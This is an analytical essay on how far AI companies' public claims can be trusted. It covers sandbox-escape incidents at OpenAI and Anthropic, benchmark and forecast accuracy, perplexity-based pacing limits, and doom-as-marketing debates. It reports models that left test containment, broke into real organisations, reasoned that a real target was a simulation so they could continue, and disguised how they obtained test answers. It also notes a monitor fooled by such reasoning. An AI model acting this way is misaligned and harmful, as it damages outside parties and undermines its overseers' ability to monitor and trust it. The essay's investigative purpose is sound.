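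David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, raised the objection that is hardest to answer, which is that METR has a reason not to press OpenAI too hard because it depends on the company for future access. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but more or less concede the point in a footnote. They write that METR relies on good relationships with companies, that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that these concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction.

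The footnote is probably accurate, because admitting it could hurt the investigators' reputation for independence. It gives readers a reason to discount the report's tone, including its praise for OpenAI's openness. It is a weaker reason to doubt the main findings, which contradicted what OpenAI had told the public and made its models look worse. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after the two days originally planned, the second time to fill gaps in the data that they had identified in their draft. This suggests that OpenAI did not want a whitewash.

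### Was Anthropic's an "operational failure"?

Anthropic started checking its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

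Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic did not say in how many of the 141,006 runs Claude reached the internet and came across a real target, so this rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks a real system when it has the chance.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic said Claude had "arguably reasonably" taken the real systems it found for part of the exercise. It also contrasted Claude, which had used an open path, with OpenAI's models, which had broken through a barrier.

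If confusion was the main cause, a model that learned its target was real should have stopped. Anthropic's July post already contained evidence that some models did not. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs against the same company that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software on a public site that programmers download from. It noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the software. Only the newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it realised its target was real.

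In September Anthropic withdrew much of its July interpretation, writing that it should not have made "such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to keep going even when that could cause harm.

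Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Anthropic's July explanation therefore fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, if "confusion" means confusion about permission, but it fits Mythos 5 badly. The most hopeful evidence in July was Anthropic's report that its most recent model, the research model, had stopped by itself. In the repeat experiments that model usually continued the attack, so Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

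Anthropic still believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is surely true, but the break-ins also required the model to behave badly, so it does not make the open connection the main cause. With the same connection, a model that checked whether it had permission, or stopped when it learned that its target was real, would have done much less damage.

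The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* defends a version of the operational reading. It treats the incidents as a fault in the supply chain for AI tests, rather than separate model failures, because they all happened in tests built by the same partner. The shared partner explains why the connection was open in those tests, but it can't explain why Mythos 5 ignored evidence that changed other copies' conclusions. Incidents of this kind can happen only where a model has a way out of the test, so they would cluster around a careless test builder whether the models were reckless or confused.

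Anthropic's count of incidents also rose, from three to four. The fourth, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and brought the total number of runs to seven. Anthropic had used AI to search its transcripts in July, but the search missed a batch from runs that turned out to have internet access, which included this incident. Anthropic found the batch while gathering material for METR, with which it has agreed an inquiry lasting at least eight weeks. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Preparing for the outside inquiry therefore improved Anthropic's account before METR had published anything.

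METR's terms are broader than they were for the OpenAI inquiry. Its investigators can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff are allowed to share confidential information with them. These terms address some criticisms of the OpenAI inquiry, but not Krueger's point about future access.

Anthropic's September post deserves more trust than its July one. In it, the company criticised its own earlier statement, admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and published the transcript of the worst incident. It also reported that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time in a simulated version of one test, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The 80% figure reflects badly on Anthropic, but the improvement helps it sell the newer models and so calls for more caution, as Anthropic acknowledges.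 The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

### Publicity, minimisation or honest error

Press coverage often used the word "rogue". For example, PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models". ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) described other AI companies as having "jumped on the bandwagon" with their own disclosures, a phrase that comes close to accusing them of wanting the attention.

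OpenAI gave people some reason to think it was using an embarrassing failure to promote its models. Its first post described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of how well recent models perform at hacking, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Even some independent observers seemed to treat the break-ins as achievements. Willison (2026), for example, called Anthropic's incidents "similar (albeit less impressive)".

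But publicity is a poor explanation for the decision to disclose. Hugging Face had already complained to the police, and the incident was likely to raise questions about liability, as The Record pointed out. Once OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, staying silent would have been dangerous, so its disclosure is weaker evidence of honesty than it would be if nobody had been investigating. Anthropic could more easily have said nothing, because its victims had not noticed, although it was preparing to sell shares at the time and a hidden break-in would have been a legal risk. Its post was also a poor advertisement, because Anthropic stressed that Claude had used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex flaws.

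The evidence that the companies played their failures down is better, and it lies in how the accounts changed.

| Subject | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: others affected | Hugging Face, then "a small number of cases" elsewhere | Dozens of outside parties notified |
| OpenAI: early signs | None mentioned | Signs in late May and an alert on 27 June |
| OpenAI: main model | "Pre-release" | A research prototype never meant for release |
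| OpenAI: type of failure | Mainly security | Misaligned behaviour |
| OpenAI: agents' aim | To obtain the test's answers | To disguise how they had got the answers |
| Anthropic: extent | Three incidents, six runs | Four incidents, seven runs |
| Anthropic: type of failure | Mainly operational | Biased reasoning and recklessness as well |
| Anthropic: newest model | Stopped when it saw the target was real | May have stopped by luck |

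Seven of the eight changes made the company look worse. The exception, about the "pre-release" model, reassured customers that they would not be buying that model. Even the most honest company would have made some changes like the other seven, because further investigation usually finds more victims and missed signs, so the pattern is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks.

The changes of interpretation are more revealing, because a first guess about causes could be wrong in either direction. There are four, two from each company, and in all four the first guess was too mild. If honest guesses erred equally often in each direction, four independent guesses would all be too mild one time in sixteen. But each company's two guesses are closely linked, so it is fairer to count them as two guesses in total, and two would both be too mild a quarter of the time. This is slight evidence of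 the bias one would expect from people who hoped for the milder explanation and had not yet tested it, but it is not evidence of lying.

Both companies had good reasons to publish quickly. Other developers needed to check their own systems, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own. The need for speed excuses gaps in the companies' accounts, but not the confidence with which they wrote them. Anthropic had found its incidents only six days before it published, and could have described what Claude did without deciding whose fault it was or comparing itself favourably with a competitor. OpenAI could have put its own role in the headline on the day it disclosed that role.

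Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, suggests separating what the models did, what the systems around them permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. This helps in judging the words used to describe the incidents. "Escape" is fair for OpenAI's agents, which defeated controls meant to keep them offline, but misleading for Anthropic's incidents, because Claude found the connection already open. "Misconfiguration" correctly describes Anthropic's tests but leaves out what Claude did with the connection. "Rogue" suggests a machine with ambitions of its own, which neither company's evidence shows. The agents were trying to pass their tests, and some knowingly took unauthorised actions to do so.

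In another post, about two separate incidents at outside testing companies, OpenAI played down a failure and advertised its models in the same sentence. It wrote that the testers' configurations and controls, "combined with the advancing capabilities of the recent models", had allowed activity beyond the intended boundaries. That sentence doesn't make clear whether the models did anything wrong.

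The law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. Both companies later found more incidents by searching harder, which suggests that their first counts were low. A developer that has not searched would have no incidents to report, even if some had occurred.

The companies' claims about their repairs have had the least outside checking. OpenAI reported that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, catching the same incident is an easy test. METR and Redwood did not examine this test. Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably catch what its models did. It also disclosed that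 another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

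## How do companies' test scores and forecasts compare with outside results?

The containment failures were few, and a company may handle any one of them unusually well or badly. Test scores and forecasts are far more numerous and usually dated, which makes it easier to compare what companies said with what outsiders found later.

### How a true score can mislead

When developers launch a model, they publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a marking scheme. An accurate score can still give the wrong impression, partly because companies choose which benchmarks to report. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, was once the standard one. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU, presumably because about 6.5% of the questions contain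 errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93%. Dropping an outdated test is reasonable, but the company can then choose a replacement that suits its model.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The 89% figure is relevant to someone who can easily recognise a correct answer, such as a hacker who sees that an attack has worked, and the 20% figure to someone who can't.

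Some models may also have seen the questions during training. If a model could solve 60% of a test without having seen it, memorising the answers to a tenth of the questions would raise its score to about 64%. Outsiders sometimes cause this problem by testing models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to OpenAI's models in a year this way.

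Unpublished variants are harder to spot. Suppose a company trains ten equally good versions of a model, tests each once, and publishes the best score. Chance makes each score vary around the true value, and the standard deviation measures the typical size of that variation. Each version has a 6.7% chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard deviations too high, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 50% (1 − 0.933¹⁰). On average, the best score is 1.54 standard deviations too high, even though nobody has altered a result. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the published score will be about 4.6 points too high on average.

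### o3 and Llama 4

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The next-best model had solved about 2%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that o3 achieved its score "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each answer.

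OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Within days, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released model and got a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's 25% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). According to BusinessGhana, the 25% was probably an upper bound from a version with more computing power than customers got. Epoch AI had also updated the problem set, which may explain some of the gap. Chen had disclosed the special conditions, but customers could not have estimated from that disclosure how much lower the ordinary score would be.

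Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI funded the benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems, and concedes that Epoch AI had not made this clear enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement. A better safeguard than the agreement was a separate set of problems that Epoch AI kept private, because a model that had memorised the others would do much worse on those. Epoch AI's later result is more credible because it embarrassed OpenAI, which had funded the test.

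Llama 4 is the best-known case of a company choosing which variant's score to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score from an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on the site before the launch. The site let some large developers do this and publish only the result they preferred.

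If all 27 models had been equally good, the best would have scored about two standard deviations above average by luck. They probably weren't equally good, so some of the winner's lead may have been real, but people who downloaded a different model didn't benefit from it. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer, and had an interest in showing that the site favoured larger rivals. They acknowledged that the site began as an academic project, and suggested that its problems had built up gradually through concessions to big companies.

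Outside tests sometimes agree with the developer's claims. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview largely supported Anthropic's account of the model's hacking skills.

### What developers leave out of their safety tests

A company may prefer a low score on a test of a dangerous ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only its results with safeguards on, even though users may later find ways around those safeguards. The paper presents a checklist, called STREAM, of what developers should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

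In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three reports. No developer gave an example question, fully described how its testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The incomplete descriptions of the testers' methods are probably the most serious problem, because readers can't tell whether a low score means the model is weak or the testers didn't try very hard.

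Each report left out a lot about even its best-documented test. For that test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

OpenAI's report also shows how much a test's format can affect the results. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so there seemed to have been no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models in its recommended format, where the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's format had hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill, though the choice was probably innocent, because SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

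Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed that Gemini was improving but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

Reed and two colleagues compared the reports with a checklist that all three had helped write. The checklist came out after the reports, so the developers had not broken any standard they had agreed to. Because some details would be dangerous to publish, Reed and colleagues gave credit when an independent body vouched for the missing information. They had chosen three of the most detailed reports available, so other developers' reports were probably worse.

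Developers also leave out less alarming subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports by developers with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The developers published little about matters such as bias and environmental impact, and their reporting on those two declined over time. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or comply with a rule. This suggests that some omissions come from indifference rather than a wish to hide something.

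### Outsiders who test old models

Academic researchers have no model to sell, but their results can understate what the best models can do because they often test weaker ones. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models. They rated the models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about nine months earlier.

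Readers often can't see the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. They imagine a medical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, with no web search or extended reasoning, and reports that language models fail at diagnosis. A journalist could in good faith report this as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated anywhere in the full text whether the researchers had turned it on.

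Small handicaps add up. If nine choices about the model and its settings each preserve 95% of its ability, and their effects are independent, the model will show only 63% of its ability (0.95⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the effects overlap in practice, so this is a rough illustration.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates for the rest. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. The two researchers did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how often a newer model would have succeeded where an older one failed. Salahshoor belongs to an AI safety group, and people in that field tend to think others underrate AI. But the researchers registered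 their analysis in advance, which limits how far they could have shaped it to suit their views.

A paper that tests an old model is good evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about current ones, because the old model would probably have failed whether or not a current one can do the task. A paper that takes a year to publish also falls further behind than it used to, because models are improving faster. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that Epoch AI's index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

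### Forecasts by executives and everyone else

Executives' predictions can be checked once the predicted date has passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

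| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

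Todd expected more progress on the two tests than most forecasters did. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote in October. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

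These results are strong evidence against the view that claims of rapid progress were mostly hype. But the measures are closely related, so once models improved faster than expected, they were bound to beat the forecasts on several tests at once. The table therefore contains fewer independent forecasting errors than rows. Test scores also rise steeply in the middle of their range, so a forecast can be wrong by 60 percentage points when its timing is off by only a year or two. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on national output or employment by now.

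Todd also has a stake in the verdict, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing executives' hype. He admits that in most of his own errors he expected slower progress than occurred.

His judgement of company leaders is also rather generous. He suggests that if they predicted something within six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months, up to three times as long as predicted. A government planning for the next decade can ignore a one-year error, but an investor who buys shares because of a prediction about next year's products can lose a lot of money.

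AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard with no named author, is much harsher. By August 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. Three of the four came from company leaders:

- Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
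- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

Musk's prediction clearly failed. The other two are harder to grade, because Amodei did not specify whose code he meant and Altman wrote only that it might happen. The one success among the five was a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which a Google DeepMind model did. Even a forecaster who is right half the time would get one or none of five predictions right about 19% of the time. The scorecard also selects what it calls the loudest predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

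Some bold predictions by people in the industry came true. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, the critic who later called the Mythos announcement overblown, dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that other developers would soon catch up with Mythos Preview was also fairly accurate, since GPT-5.5 was only a few months behind.

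A forecast's score can depend on the grading method, even when the forecasters grade themselves. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in 2025, in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace when averaged across categories of prediction. Averaging across individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo published all three figures and used the lowest, which made their forecast look least accurate. By July 2026, with more data, their estimate had risen to about 75%.

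### Measuring a model's power by perplexity

Benchmarks become less informative over time, and companies choose which ones to report, so a measure that doesn't rely on test questions would be useful. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

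A language model reads text in tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.625, which multiply to 1/16, for a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

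Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the yearly fall in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

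Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He wrote that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, which is a disadvantage for OpenAI. But the chart also shows investors that OpenAI's progress has sped up, and it appeared while the company was trying to raise money and its revenue was flat. Outsiders can't rerun the measurement, because OpenAI has the text and most of the models.

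Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If a model divided the example passage into two tokens instead of four and still gave the whole passage a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4, though it had predicted the text equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because the sample of text was small.

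Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised OpenAI for sharing the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but identified three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz noticed the same problem in OpenAI's chart, which shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart.

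In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, about half as fast as the best models did. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It may not hold, because companies facing a limit would put more effort into the later stage of training.

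Kaplan also argues that a developer could get around the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Companies that publish their loss to impress people want a low number, but under the limit they would want a high one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

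Perplexity can rank models wrongly even when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model does not always get the better (lower) perplexity, because the measure also rewards confidence. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right, with a perplexity of 1.67. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth. It gets one wrong but has a lower perplexity, 1.11.

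Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. He cites evidence that flawed training tasks at Anthropic contributed to recent incidents, and this admission makes his objection more credible. Anthropic also argued in its reply that companies could use the delay to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

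Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but claims about speeding up research are among the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic is OpenAI's main competitor and has its own plan for slowing development, so it has some reason to find fault with OpenAI's plan. That motive matters little for Kaplan's main objection, because outsiders can test the released OpenAI models he compares.

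Pachocki had already conceded several of these points. Larsen and colleagues list four: companies are hard to compare, perplexity is only weakly linked to particular dangers, progress outside pretraining is neglected, and it is uncertain how low perplexity can go. They would still support a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki did not name a third party.

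## Are warnings of catastrophe a form of marketing?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time for the result to be useful, whereas a benchmark forecast can be checked within a year or two. People therefore tend to judge extinction forecasts by the motives of whoever makes them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company over the same fear. Within days, critics called the warnings a sales pitch.

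### How fear might sell software

The critics' argument combines three claims. The first is that warning that a technology could destroy the world also promotes it, because anything that powerful must be able to do office work. The second is that alarming statements win press coverage that a company would otherwise have to buy. The third is that when newspapers and legislators focus on extinction, they have less time for the harm AI is already doing, such as copyright infringement, biased decisions and pollution.

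Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a careful version of the marketing argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that AI companies have absorbed so much capital that they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the species. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He thinks a warning can be sincere and still sell, "intentional or not", and that the danger may be real, and he does not accuse anyone of lying.

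Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories about escaping agents attract press coverage and impress potential investors, and that the environmental damage AI companies do is the greater threat. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, writes that companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the newspaper space that predictions of catastrophe get, and complains that journalists repeat round-number probabilities without asking for evidence.

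Jones calls the practice "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He applied it to critics who believe a company's boasts and then denounce the company for them. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray has accepted the claim and helps Meta sell advertising.

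Vinsel later discussed AI doom in the same terms in a Vice interview, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. By 2026 Jones was using the word for companies' criticism of themselves. That is a more serious charge, because a company that exaggerates its own danger may gain much more than a critic who is taken in by hype. The charge is older than the September warnings. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the line "The paranoia is the marketing" about Sam Altman, who had called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history.

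Danger is weaker evidence of usefulness than it seems, since a model could be excellent at hacking and still bad at filing expenses. Hubinger and Coxon were also warning about systems that escape human control, which gives customers a reason not to trust an agent with their passwords. The argument that danger implies usefulness is more persuasive to investors, who are buying a share of what future models will earn. It is strongest when the dangerous skill is one that customers want to buy. Security teams pay for models that find software flaws, so an announcement that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerously good at finding them also advertised the model to those teams.

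The warnings do attract press coverage, but its value as publicity depends on its content. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", words a company's publicity department would be unlikely to choose.

### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the fullest case that the warnings are a distraction, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. In March, some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic backed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside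 pandemics and nuclear war. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating that sentence and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen pushed a few months later to weaken much of the Act.

The order of events fits the argument but does not prove it. Von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law to help European industry, regardless of what anyone said about extinction. Kayser-Bril also notes that American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But models improved a lot between 2021 and 2023, and officials who noticed this would have had a reason to add it without any prompting from companies. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

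A poll from October 2026, taken after a month of extinction warnings, suggests that fear of extinction does not displace concern about ordinary harms. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also rated environmental harm as highly important. The poll cannot show how people would have answered without the warnings, and it does not measure how legislators or editors spend their time, which is where distraction would matter most.

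*AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) complains instead that the press's obsession with doomsday hides the fact that American regulators no longer function. This could be true even if the companies had nothing to do with the obsession, since newspapers like to run frightening stories anyway.

Jones also notes that the companies have predicted disasters for years and none has happened. This is much weaker evidence against the warnings than it seems. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. If that figure had been right in March 2023, when the moratorium letter appeared, the chance of no disaster by September 2026 would have been 96% (0.9^0.35). Jones himself says the threat is "very real", and mentions rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure. He mostly objects to the exaggeration and the round numbers.

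The people who make the marketing argument have their own interests. Jones's article appears on the site of Pull the Plug, a campaign that asks readers for donations, and Bode and Marx both sell subscriptions. Some other supporters want the opposite policy. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the idea that AI safety is a "psyop" to persuade the public to leave AI unregulated. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings.

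### Are independent experts as worried?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) replies that all such stories are "clearly false". He gives three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, company leaders had the same fears before they had companies, and the plot would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander writes a widely read blog and helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, so he would be embarrassed if the fears turned out to be a sales trick.

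For the first, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or cause a comparably lasting and serious "disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

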